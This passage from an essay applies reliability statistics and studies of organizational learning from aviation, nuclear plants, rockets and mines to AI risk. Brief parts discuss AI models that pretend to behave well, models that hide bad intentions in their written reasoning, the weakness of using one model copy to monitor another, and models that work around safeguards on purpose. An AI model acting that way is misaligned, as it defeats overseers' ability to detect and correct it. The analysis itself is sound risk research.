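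Even gradual progress in AI's abilities could suddenly change how much harm is possible. If each fission in a reactor causes 0.99 further fissions on average, the chain reaction dies out, and if it causes 1.01, the reaction grows. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, they approached this threshold gradually, measuring the neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium. They accurately predicted when the reaction would sustain itself because they had a theory connecting measurements below the threshold to what would happen at it.

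AI developers can also take small steps, but they have no such theory. Pachocki concedes that developers lack a satisfactory account of how a model's behavior generalizes to new situations, and thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Wildavsky wrote that only theory is left when experience is unsafe. Developers can hardly rely on theory for now, so it is more important to find out how much they can learn from experience that is still safe.

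The incidents of 2026 support Christiano in one respect, because models misbehaved visibly, and with limited damage, before any of them could cause an unrecoverable disaster. But the incidents do not refute the premise about strategic good behavior, since they show that some models are bad at pretending to behave well, and later models may be better at it.

### Reliable companies and a resilient society

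*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023) recommends that AI developers learn from high-reliability organizations and build a strong safety culture. Some writers on AI safety go further and want companies to reach that standard before they build systems that could cause a catastrophe. They argue that careful, gradual development requires a company to make many difficult decisions correctly, including when to stop, and that a company under commercial pressure cannot acquire the necessary habits quickly.

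One hospital system's experience gives a rough idea of how long gradual learning might take. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its rate of serious safety events declined over about eight years as it changed its management and culture. This is one organization's account of its own progress, and hospitals get much quicker feedback on their errors than AI researchers do. Eight years is also a long time for AI companies, because they replace their models every few months.

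Becoming a high-reliability organization would help a company notice warnings and act on them. It would help much less with a danger that gives no warning, or with a remedy that stops working on a more capable model. AI developers could copy the checklists of aircraft carrier crews without understanding their own technology as well as the crews understand theirs. If managers mistook completed checklists for evidence of safety, adopting these practices could encourage the normalization of deviance they were meant to prevent.

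Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus on the world outside AI companies. They regard AI as transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, a view close to Wildavsky's.

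A more resilient society can survive more kinds of failure, so fewer failures would leave nobody able to try again. For example, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorses a California bill that would require companies that synthesize DNA to follow federal screening standards. Such screening could stop someone from obtaining a dangerous virus even if every safeguard inside the AI model had failed, regardless of who built the model.

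This approach works best against misuse and against harms that spread as people adopt AI. It protects less well against a system that is trying to defeat the defenses, since that system would not have to wait for slow-moving organizations to adopt it. Developers may also want advanced AI to strengthen those defenses. Pachocki considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

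### The cruxes

Much of the dispute is about how far lessons from weaker systems can lower the risk from the first dangerous one. Suppose that, without those lessons, the first system able to cause an unrecoverable disaster would do so with probability *p*. Let *e* be the share of this risk that comes from faults that also show up in weaker systems. Let *u* be the share of those faults, weighted by risk, that developers notice and fix, and *t* the share of the fixes, weighted in the same way, that still work on the dangerous system. The remaining risk is

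*q* = *p*(1 − *eut*).

If *p* is 50% and each of the three shares is 0.8, the remaining risk is about 24%. Reducing it to 1% would require shares of about 0.993. But if *p* is 5%, shares of about 0.93 are enough. Two people can therefore agree about every incident and every experiment and still disagree about whether to go on, because they started with different estimates of how dangerous an unprepared attempt would be.

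Christiano and Yudkowsky differ mainly on how much evidence exists, *e*. Christiano expects weaker systems to display many of the important problems, while Yudkowsky thinks some of the worst may first appear in a system that is already able to win. The amount of evidence can also change over time. OpenAI avoids training its models on their written reasoning because that could teach them to hide bad intentions, but Pachocki reports that the company is still becoming less able to rely on reading it. Developers could therefore see fewer of the warning signs as the models become more dangerous.

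For decades, the main disagreement between high-reliability theorists and their critics has been over whether organizations use the evidence (*u*). The Dutch safety professionals' ratings implied that at most 38% of their organizations completed the whole learning cycle. If AI developers fixed only that share of the faults they could have found, a risk of 50% would fall no lower than 31%, even if every fault showed up early and every fix carried over. The comparison is crude, since a share of organizations is not a share of faults, but it shows how much better AI developers would have to be at learning than ordinary companies.

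Whether the lessons carry over (*t*) depends mostly on the technology. Developers can partly test this by fixing a fault in one model and checking whether the same method works on a more capable one. They can repeat the check for each new model that is still safe to test. But they cannot test the step from the last of those models to the first dangerous one, and they may not know in advance which step that is.

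## How much a record without disaster can prove

AI developers have released many models without causing a catastrophe, but a short clean record does little to distinguish a safe process from a dangerous one. A process that caused a disaster once in every fifty releases on average would still have a two-in-three chance of getting through the first twenty without one. Simple statistics show how much risk a clean record can rule out, and why airliners are one of the few hazardous technologies with a record long enough to prove a great deal.

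### The rule of three

Suppose a developer has made *n* releases, and each had the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, whatever happened with the others. The chance that all of them went well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean record would be surprising, so the record counts against large values of *p*. Statisticians commonly reject the values that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they keep satisfies

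(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials without a failure. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, that bound is 15% per release, or 14% by exact calculation.

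The true chance could be far below this bound, even one in a million, and the record would look the same. But a developer that offers only its record as evidence cannot rule out a 14% chance of catastrophe per release. If that were the true chance, another 20 releases would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

The Space Shuttle flew 87 missions between the loss of Challenger and Columbia's last flight, and all of them returned safely. At 95% confidence, that record could show only that the chance of losing a crew was below about 3.4% per flight, or roughly one in thirty.

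The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. When Leveson and her colleagues wrote about the near misses Sagan described, no nuclear weapon had exploded by accident in more than sixty years. Treating each year as a trial gives a bound of about 5% a year. Counting every weapon separately would give a far lower bound per weapon, but the weapons share designs, crews and procedures, so one fault could affect many of them.

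AI developers have the same choice. If a model held three billion conversations without a disaster, the rule would give an upper bound on the risk of disaster of one in a billion per conversation. But the same model, with the same faults, took part in all of them, so they are not three billion independent tests of what it would do in a new situation. And if the company expected thirty billion conversations the next year, a rate of one in a billion would still mean about thirty disasters.

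For some technologies, society wants a failure rate so low that no test could demonstrate it. American aviation rules require that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. This limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives 114,000 years, which is one billion hours. But a system that failed once in a billion hours on average would pass a test of that length 37% of the time, so passing would be weak evidence. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the three-billion-hour test would take more than three centuries.

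### Even odds of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives the worst failure rate that a record allows. People deciding whether to use a system often want to know instead how likely it is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) answered this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* for an observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about the system.

They assumed that the system has some constant failure rate, and that the observer initially considers every rate equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, high rates have become much less plausible than low ones. Averaging over all the rates that remain, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

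*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running another 1,000 without failing, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must therefore first see it run for a billion hours without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this starting point is unrealistic. It makes a rate between one and two failures an hour as likely as a rate between zero and one, although nobody would test a program they expected to crash every half hour. Assuming that every order of magnitude is equally likely would be a more natural way to represent ignorance, but it yields no usable prediction until a failure has occurred.

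Observers usually know something about a system before they test it, and a more favorable opinion beforehand leads to a more favorable one afterward. But the final opinion then depends almost entirely on the initial one. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will last a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. One set of prior beliefs that would lead to this conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance of lasting that long, and passing the test raises the chance to only 50%.

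A similar calculation applies to organizations that have used the same development method several times. If the method succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and the observer at first considered every success rate equally likely, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 20 releases this is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5% chance of failure. The rule of three produced 14% because it gives the highest failure rate that the record has not ruled out, whereas 4.5% is an average over all possible rates.

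Twenty releases without a catastrophe can still be strong evidence against a very high risk, but they do little to distinguish a serious risk from a negligible one. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe per release is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After 20 clean releases, the probability they give to the higher figure should fall from 50% to 11%. If they were instead evenly split between 1% and 0.01%, it should fall only to 45%.

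Civil engineers can often avoid the problem by testing under harsher conditions than they expect in use. If a bridge holds 200 tonnes in a test, they can be fairly sure it will hold 100, because the strain on it rises smoothly with the load. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software usually lacks this continuity. A program can handle millions of inputs and fail on one that looks no harder than the rest, and engineers often cannot say what it would mean to "overload" a program.

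They also considered other evidence, including mathematical proofs, good development practice and several independently written versions of the same program. Each adds some confidence, but not the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements. For instance, a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and thought its basic message still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, but as those hours increase, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the test can detect a wrong answer. They also wrote that how reliable anyone can show software to be depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.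 They therefore rejected a common reading of their work, that no software can be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

Their practical advice was to avoid needing such proof. British guidance for designers of nuclear plants was to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed, and to get the rest of the required reliability from separate safety mechanisms. This is a statistical argument for limiting the damage first, because if nobody can show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, it is better to make sure that nobody's life depends on that system.

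### What goes wrong when the system changes

All these calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same from one trial to the next, that people would recognize a failure if it happened, and that future use will resemble past use. The record also has to include the organizations that failed. If a disaster would have closed the company responsible, then every company still operating has a clean record, so researchers can't learn the odds of disaster by visiting them.

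Developers break the first assumption whenever they change the system, even to make it safer. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most models of software reliability assume that every repair works. But a programmer who fixes one fault may introduce another, which could be far worse. Much of the count effectively starts again after each repair, because developers would have to run the repaired program for a long time without a new failure to be confident that it is even as safe as it was just before the last failure.

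Repairs also improve reliability less and less. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them early and the rarer ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was about 22 times the program's average time between failures at that point. After 130, it was about 70 times. Testing time had grown almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures had grown less than fourfold. Separate data from some large systems showed that about a third of the faults were so rare that each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. In some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to do harm as good.

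When AI developers replace one model with another, they change much more than a repair would, so a clean record with the old model may be only weak evidence that the new one is safe.

### Why jetliners are the exception

Aviation seems to contradict this argument. Regulators approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, based partly on calculations that its critical systems will fail less than once in a billion hours. Those calculations should be worthless, yet airliners turn out to be about as safe as the regulators predict. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, calls this the aviation paradox.

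In principle, the regulators get their figures by testing components and multiplying the probabilities of failure. If a component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, then two of them side by side have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided that the failures are independent. Downer doubts that anyone could do this accurately enough, because the tests only approximate real flight. For example, engineers test whether an engine can survive hitting birds by firing dead ones into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but they still disagree about what kind to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Even a tiny mismatch between test and reality can matter when the claim is one failure in a billion hours.

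According to Downer, aviation regulators mostly use a simpler method, which is to judge a new aircraft by the record of earlier ones. They check how those aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the design changes will not make the new one less reliable, and assume that it will be about as reliable as its predecessors. Three things make this possible.

Airlines have enormous service experience. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 998 million departures by larger commercial jets since 1959, excluding jets built in China and the former Soviet Union. The industry also investigates its failures, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years to find out why an aircraft crashed. It learned to avoid square-cornered windows after two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1954. Stress had concentrated at the corners, and pressure tests had not revealed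 the danger.

The third condition is what Downer calls *design stability*, which means keeping a design nearly unchanged so that past experience still applies to it. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airliner for almost seventy years. They adopted electronic flight controls and new composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised to save fuel. Without this restraint, experience would soon go out of date, as would many lessons from accidents, because they are often about very specific details.

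Downer explains persuasively how the industry became so safe, but he goes too far in suggesting that its record has confirmed the billion-hour figures. The same Boeing report counts 1.97 billion flight hours since 1959. Even if a certain kind of system had never failed on any of those aircraft, those hours would fall short of the three billion that the rule of three requires. Adding up the hours of all the different critical systems on each aircraft would give a larger total, but engineers cannot learn much about rudders from the record of fuel pumps. The record is consistent with a rate of one failure in a billion hours but does not prove it for any single system.

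The airline industry knows very well how often its aircraft crash. Boeing lists 645 fatal accidents, or about one for every 1.5 million departures. With that many accidents, chance leaves the long-run average uncertain by only about 8% either way. The rate was 60% lower in the latest decade than in the one before. (Boeing left out the 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171 because its category was still undetermined, which makes little difference to the totals.) Airlines can measure their safety with this precision because they have had hundreds of fatal accidents to count, and no organization could do the same for a disaster it could survive only once.

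A past safety record is also weaker evidence of future safety if the manufacturer changes. In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had failed to install its bolts. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found this lapse more worrying than a subtle engineering failure would have been. Boeing had built its reliability on expensive choices that regulators could never fully specify or enforce, such as delaying an attractive innovation. A company that fails to install bolts may also have stopped making those choices, and the effect on accident rates could take many years to appear.

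### Reactors and Concorde

Nuclear regulators use similar calculations, but they lack the experience that makes aviation's predictions reliable. Downer counted roughly 400 commercial reactors operating just before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. He says that even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only a tenth of those needed to prove the required reliability. Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. They come in several basic types, each with several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local risks such as floods and earthquakes.

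The variety of reactor designs weakens conclusions drawn from either accidents or accident-free years. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts often said that the accidents had little relevance to other reactors because the designs were different. Downer replies that if an accident in one design is no evidence about the safety of another, then neither are years without an accident.

It is easier to show that a technology is less safe than its makers said. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown for every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, which would mean one every three to nine years with 400 reactors. A few accidents are enough to discredit a claim that meltdowns are practically impossible, but thousands of accident-free years would not prove it. Downer concludes that governments should go back to studying what a meltdown would do, instead of dismissing it as too improbable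 to plan for.

Concorde shows how little a small fleet's record can prove about safety in either direction. The supersonic airliner differed from standard airliners in its wings, alloys, cruising altitude and much else. Only 14 entered service. They had no fatal crashes from 1976 until July 2000, when one crashed on takeoff from Paris.

Downer says that Concorde made about 50,000 flights in all. Its one crash is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. If the rate were 1 in 9,000, that many flights would produce between five and six crashes on average, and no more than one only 2.5% of the time. If it were 1 in 2 million, there would be a 2.5% chance of any crash at all.

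Downer compares Concorde with the Boeing 737, but his figure of about 232 million 737 flights over the same period needs correcting. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) counts only 430 million departures by all the larger Western commercial jets from 1959 to 2003. Its loss counts and rates imply about 54 million flights for the oldest 737s and 46 million for the second generation. The newest models had not yet lost an aircraft, so their flights cannot be calculated this way, but they had been in service for only a few years. The website AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* gives an even lower total of 76 million 737 flights by the end of 2004. Downer's Concorde figure looks too low, since Boeing's loss rate implies about 88,000 flights and AirDisaster gives 80,000.

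With 88,000 flights, the plausible range for Concorde's crash rate becomes about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 3.5 million flights. The correction doesn't affect Downer's main point, because the 737 still flew about a thousand times as often. But the crash alone doesn't support his further conclusions that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it. Even if Concorde had been as safe as the average jet in Boeing's figures, it would have had roughly a one in seven chance of losing at least one aircraft. Downer's better argument is that the design was too new for anyone to know how safe it was.

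A table of accident rates would have ranked Concorde among the safest airliners in the world the day before its crash, when none had been lost, and among the worst the day after. The aircraft had not changed, and both rankings were weak evidence of how safe it was.

### What precursors add

Organizations that cannot wait for disasters can count the events that would have to happen first. Suppose a plant has an *initiating event*, such as a power cut, on average 0.2 times a year. Two safety barriers stand between that event and a disaster, and each fails 5% of the time when needed. If they fail independently, the rate of disaster is

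0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year,

or once in 2,000 years. Nobody could measure this rate by waiting. Proving it by the rule of three would take about 6,000 quiet years. But engineers can measure power cuts and the failures of each barrier much sooner, because these are far more common.

The multiplication is only as good as the assumption of independence. Suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables the other as well, such as a shared supply of contaminated fuel. The chance that both fail when needed is then

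0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.007.

Multiplying this by 0.2 gives about 0.0014 disasters a year, or roughly one every 700 years. The plant is almost three times as dangerous as before, even though each barrier is just as reliable.

Ten years without a disaster is too short a record to distinguish these two plants. The safer one has a 99.5% chance of going a decade without a disaster, and the other has a 98.6% chance. A clean record would have to last about 3,300 years to favor the safer plant by odds of 20 to 1.

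Precursors can distinguish the two cases much sooner. If a hundred such plants tested both barriers together once a month, they would run 12,000 tests in ten years. Engineers should find both barriers out of action about 30 times if they fail independently, and about 84 times if they share a cause in the way described. That difference is too large to put down to chance. Nobody would be hurt, because no initiating event would be under way during the tests. A single plant would run only 120 tests in that time and would average less than one double failure in either case, so the plants have to pool their results.

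Tests also reveal a shared cause of failure only if it is present during the tests. According to Downer, Fukushima's safety assessments rested on mistaken beliefs about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators would fail independently. Monthly tests on dry days would not have exposed either mistake.

A backup may give almost no protection if it shares the main system's faults. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. The rocket's guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup. The backup failed milliseconds later for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. AI developers take a similar risk if they use one copy of a model to monitor another, since both may have the same fault.

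### The American precursor program and its blind spot

The NRC has applied this method to reactors for more than four decades. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), in 1978 a review committee recommended analyzing precursors, but the agency set up the program only after the Three Mile Island accident a year later.

Its staff assess equipment that was out of order for a time. They also analyze initiating events, such as a loss of outside power, and calculate how likely each event was to end in core damage, given what was working or broken at the time.

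The results include dangers that a list of accidents would omit. In 2024 the Catawba plant discovered that a failed controller for a ventilation fan had left an emergency generator unable to do its job for 274 days. The plant did not suffer a disaster in that time, but the failure added between one in a million and one in 100,000 to the chance of core damage. That July, one of the South Texas reactors lost outside power and shut down automatically. The emergency generators started, and the staff estimated a four in a million chance that the event would have damaged the core.

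According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), power companies filed 165 event reports in 2024. The program screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24. It recorded ten precursors for that year and 74 for the decade from 2015, the lowest ten-year total in its history.

The decade's total is less reassuring than it sounds, because two events accounted for about 65% of it. Both were losses of outside power, each with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage. Their average risk was more than sixty times that of the other 72 events. An industry could halve its number of precursors and still become more dangerous if the remaining ones were this severe.

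The NRC also found no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors over the decade, and took this as a sign that the companies' risk management was effective. With so few events, even quite large changes would not be statistically significant. If 30 of the 74 precursors had come in the first five years and 44 in the last five, the increase of almost half would still not be significant in a simple comparison. Precursors involving emergency generators did rise recently, to 16 in three years, which equals the highest number the program has recorded in any three-year period.

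A more basic weakness is that the NRC's computer model of a plant can assign probabilities only to the accident paths it contains, so it may rate a strange event as harmless even if that event is the first step toward an accident nobody has imagined. According to the 2024 report, the program had identified "no new component failure modes or mechanisms". After decades of operating similar equipment, engineers may now know nearly all the ways a reactor can fail. But the program would also have found nothing new if its screening had missed the first signs of an unknown failure mode, since most of the screening criteria concern problems in systems that engineers already know to be important.

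The staff have some protection against this. One criterion lets reviewers keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage, and the analysts revise their models when an event shows that something is missing from them. But experience has gaps too. Corcoran (2004) remarks in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* that experts and laypeople are very good at recognizing the precursors of a disaster after it has happened.

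Aviation has discovered some unimagined paths to disaster through near misses. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had considered losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. A precursor calculation done the week before would have multiplied four small probabilities, one for each engine, and put the risk at almost zero. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash, and everyone survived. The industry could then add ash to its list of dangers and apply the lesson to hundreds of millions of later flights.

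The program also leaves out security-related reports. The usual calculations cover equipment failures and human mistakes, not an attacker who waits until one barrier is down and then disables the other. Against such an attacker, the two 5% probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If advanced AI models might deliberately work around their safeguards, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear, developers cannot estimate the danger by testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the results. They would need to have a capable adversary, human or AI, attack all the safeguards at once, and even then they would learn only about the attacks this adversary had thought of.

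## What organizations do after failures and near misses

Precursors and near misses make an organization safer only if it changes something in response. Sagan and Vaughan showed how organizations can fail to change, but case studies can't show how common this is. Other researchers have followed whole industries for years, counting accidents to see whether the organizations that had them became safer. Serious accidents usually seem to have led to improvement, while minor accidents and near misses led to much less, and some of the improvement disappeared within a few years. A statistical criticism casts doubt on even the improvement after serious accidents.

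### Evidence that accidents make organizations safer

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit, whose failures are fairly common and hard to hide. Their 2010 article, summarized in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Using a regression model, they found that organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

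They also estimated that, after a year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, after five years an organization would still have more than half of the lessons from failure and less than 1% of the lessons from success. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) adds that the two researchers found little significant learning from success, though they did not rule it out in other industries.

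Rockets also improved between 1957 and 2004 for reasons unrelated to any one organization's failures. Researchers can adjust for such trends, but they cannot assign failures at random, so they may credit a failure with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined whether American coal mines became safer after accidents. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. After a fatal accident, a mine was about 85% less likely to have another over the next two years. The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by 7%, and only for a year.

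The 85% figure may be based on very few accidents. Madsen estimated that a typical mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years. At that rate, the two-year periods after all 938 accidents would contain about 7.5 further fatal accidents, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines that have had an accident are probably more dangerous than average, so the actual counts were probably higher, but a few more accidents could still have changed the estimate considerably.

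Madsen also found evidence of vicarious learning, or learning from other organizations' failures. A fatal accident at one mine lowered the chance of a fatal accident at any mine in the country by about 2.5% to 3%. This small effect may save more lives than the 85% reduction, which prevents about 0.007 fatal accidents over two years at a typical mine. American mines had about 39 fatal accidents a year in Madsen's data, so a 2.5% to 3% reduction across all of them would prevent about one a year. In the formula N(*p* − *q*)C, the drop in risk is tiny, but N covers the whole industry.

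*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) analyzed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was near the level it aspired to, the railroad benefited more from its own experience. When the rate was further from that level, the railroad benefited less from its own accidents and more from those of other railroads. Because the study measured accident costs per mile, some of the improvement could have come from less costly accidents rather than fewer accidents.

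*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviewed this research and found that organizations usually learned more from accidents that were recent, costly or widely reported. Airlines also learned more from accidents with complex causes, possibly because these are harder to dismiss as one pilot's mistake.

Individuals may learn less from their own failures than organizations learn from theirs. Heart surgeons' own successes improved their later results more than their own failures did, while other surgeons' failures helped considerably. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that surgeons blamed their own failures on things they could not control and other surgeons' failures on what those surgeons had done. In the experiments reported in UChicago News' *Why you may learn less from failure than success*, people also learned less from their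 own failures than from their own successes, but they learned equally well from other people's failures and successes.

Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) contrast these experiments with studies of workplaces, where failure often seems to teach more than success because it gets people's attention and makes them feel they must respond. An organization also has an advantage over a surgeon because it can ask people who did not cause an accident to investigate it.

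### Learning that appears in random data

The studies of launches and railroads may overstate how much organizations learned. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that a common method can produce evidence of learning where there is none. Researchers using this method count an organization's past successes and failures, then estimate how each count affects the chance that the next attempt will fail.

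At a hypothetical hospital, every operation has a fixed 1% chance of killing the patient, and nobody learns anything. If the operations are grouped by the number of deaths that came before them, each group is a run of survivals that ends with a death, because that death starts the next group. Within a group, the death therefore always comes when the count of past survivals is highest, so the regression estimates that success makes an operation more dangerous. Because the death rate isn't actually rising, the regression offsets this false effect with a second one, in which past deaths make operations safer.

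Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of random data, each with 1,000 attempts and a 1% failure rate. The method found statistically significant "learning" in far more than the 5% of sets expected by chance. One reason is that the running counts never settle around a fixed average, which makes the usual significance test unreliable.

Bennett and Snyder then studied 111,719 liver transplants that American hospitals performed from 1989 to 2011. The common method suggested that hospitals learned a great deal from deaths within a day of surgery. But when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones, the same method produced an effect about twice as large. When they instead looked at what happened just after a death, they found no direct evidence of learning. The next patient at the same hospital was about 70% more likely than average to die within a day, although this estimate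 was imprecise. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants made no clear difference.

This test could easily miss slow learning. Hospitals in the data averaged one transplant about every nine days, so ten transplants took roughly three months. A hospital that investigated a death and changed its procedures half a year later would appear to have learned nothing. Bennett and Snyder also had no information on individual surgeons.

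They list the launch and railroad studies among those that used similar methods. They did not rerun those studies, and they caution that the adjustments in such studies may have reduced the problem. The evidence that organizations learn from serious failures is therefore weaker than the number of supporting studies suggests. Madsen's coal-mine study is not on their list, and its finding that the benefit fades after two years is harder to explain as an effect of steadily growing counts.

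### Near misses that look like successes

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people learn from near misses. Participants evaluated the manager of a space project. The manager made the same decisions in each version, but the project succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the manager much the same after a lucky escape as after a success.

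In another experiment, students operated a simulated rover day by day and could look up the estimated probability of wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley gave all the students the same data on past failures, but told only some of them about earlier near misses. The students who knew about the near misses made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that the near misses made these students feel safer without changing the risk they calculated.

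People make this mistake when they revise their estimate of the danger based on the outcome but ignore how narrow the escape was. In an example with invented numbers, a crew thinks a shortcut is equally likely to be fairly safe or very dangerous. If it is fairly safe, 10% of attempts end in an accident and 10% in a near miss. If it is very dangerous, 40% end in an accident and 40% in a near miss. The crew should first expect an accident in 25% of attempts. Then it tries the shortcut and has a near miss. If it considers only that there was no accident, it will lower its estimate to 22%. But near misses are four times as common when the shortcut is very dangerous, so the crew should raise its estimate to 34%.

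The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later dangers and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. They may become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, did not find the same bias. In their experiment, 160 paid participants used a roulette wheel on which one of 18 fields meant a large loss. Stopping on a field next to it counted as a near miss. Near misses had no significant effect on how much participants privately valued insurance against the loss. When participants had to compete for insurance in a market, buyers offered about 12% more after a near miss, so they took less risk rather than more.

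Heinrich and colleagues describe Dillon and Tinsley's scenarios as hypothetical, although the rover experiment included payoffs for the students. A more important difference is that participants knew the roulette wheel's exact odds. A near miss on the wheel gave them no information about the next spin, whereas a near miss in a factory may reveal that a safeguard has failed. The roulette experiment shows that near misses do not always make people reckless, but it can't show whether people interpret them correctly when there is something to learn. Each person also saw only about two near misses, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

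Banks seem to have learned more from near failures than from actual ones, according to a study by Kim and Miner that Dahlin and colleagues discuss. A bank that nearly fails may struggle for months before it recovers, so its managers can hardly mistake the experience for success. They also stay in the industry and can explain what they did, whereas other banks soon forget a bank that has closed. A near miss that lasts a few seconds has neither advantage.

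### Which near misses airlines learned from

Airlines put more effort into collecting reports of near misses than almost any other industry. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 to examine how airlines responded to near misses. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss only when it belonged to a recognized category that had already caused accidents. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines also improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines.

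The airlines used near misses to prevent accidents like those they already knew about, but they tended to overlook near misses that could have warned them of something new. The British Airways 747 that lost all four engines in volcanic ash in 1982 was an exception, probably because nobody could mistake that flight for a routine success. This tendency is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prevent the first disaster of a new kind.

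In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 approached Burbank, California, steeply and too fast. The aircraft ran off the end of a short runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley saw this as normalization of deviance, because earlier crews had often landed safely after approaching the same way. If any of those landings had used nearly all of the runway, the airline could have learned from it that the margin was small.

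Even a careful count of near misses can be hard to interpret. Researchers monitored four American airports for a month and counted how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. No taxiing aircraft collided. Georgetown University reports the counts in the first two columns below, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
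|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, New York | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
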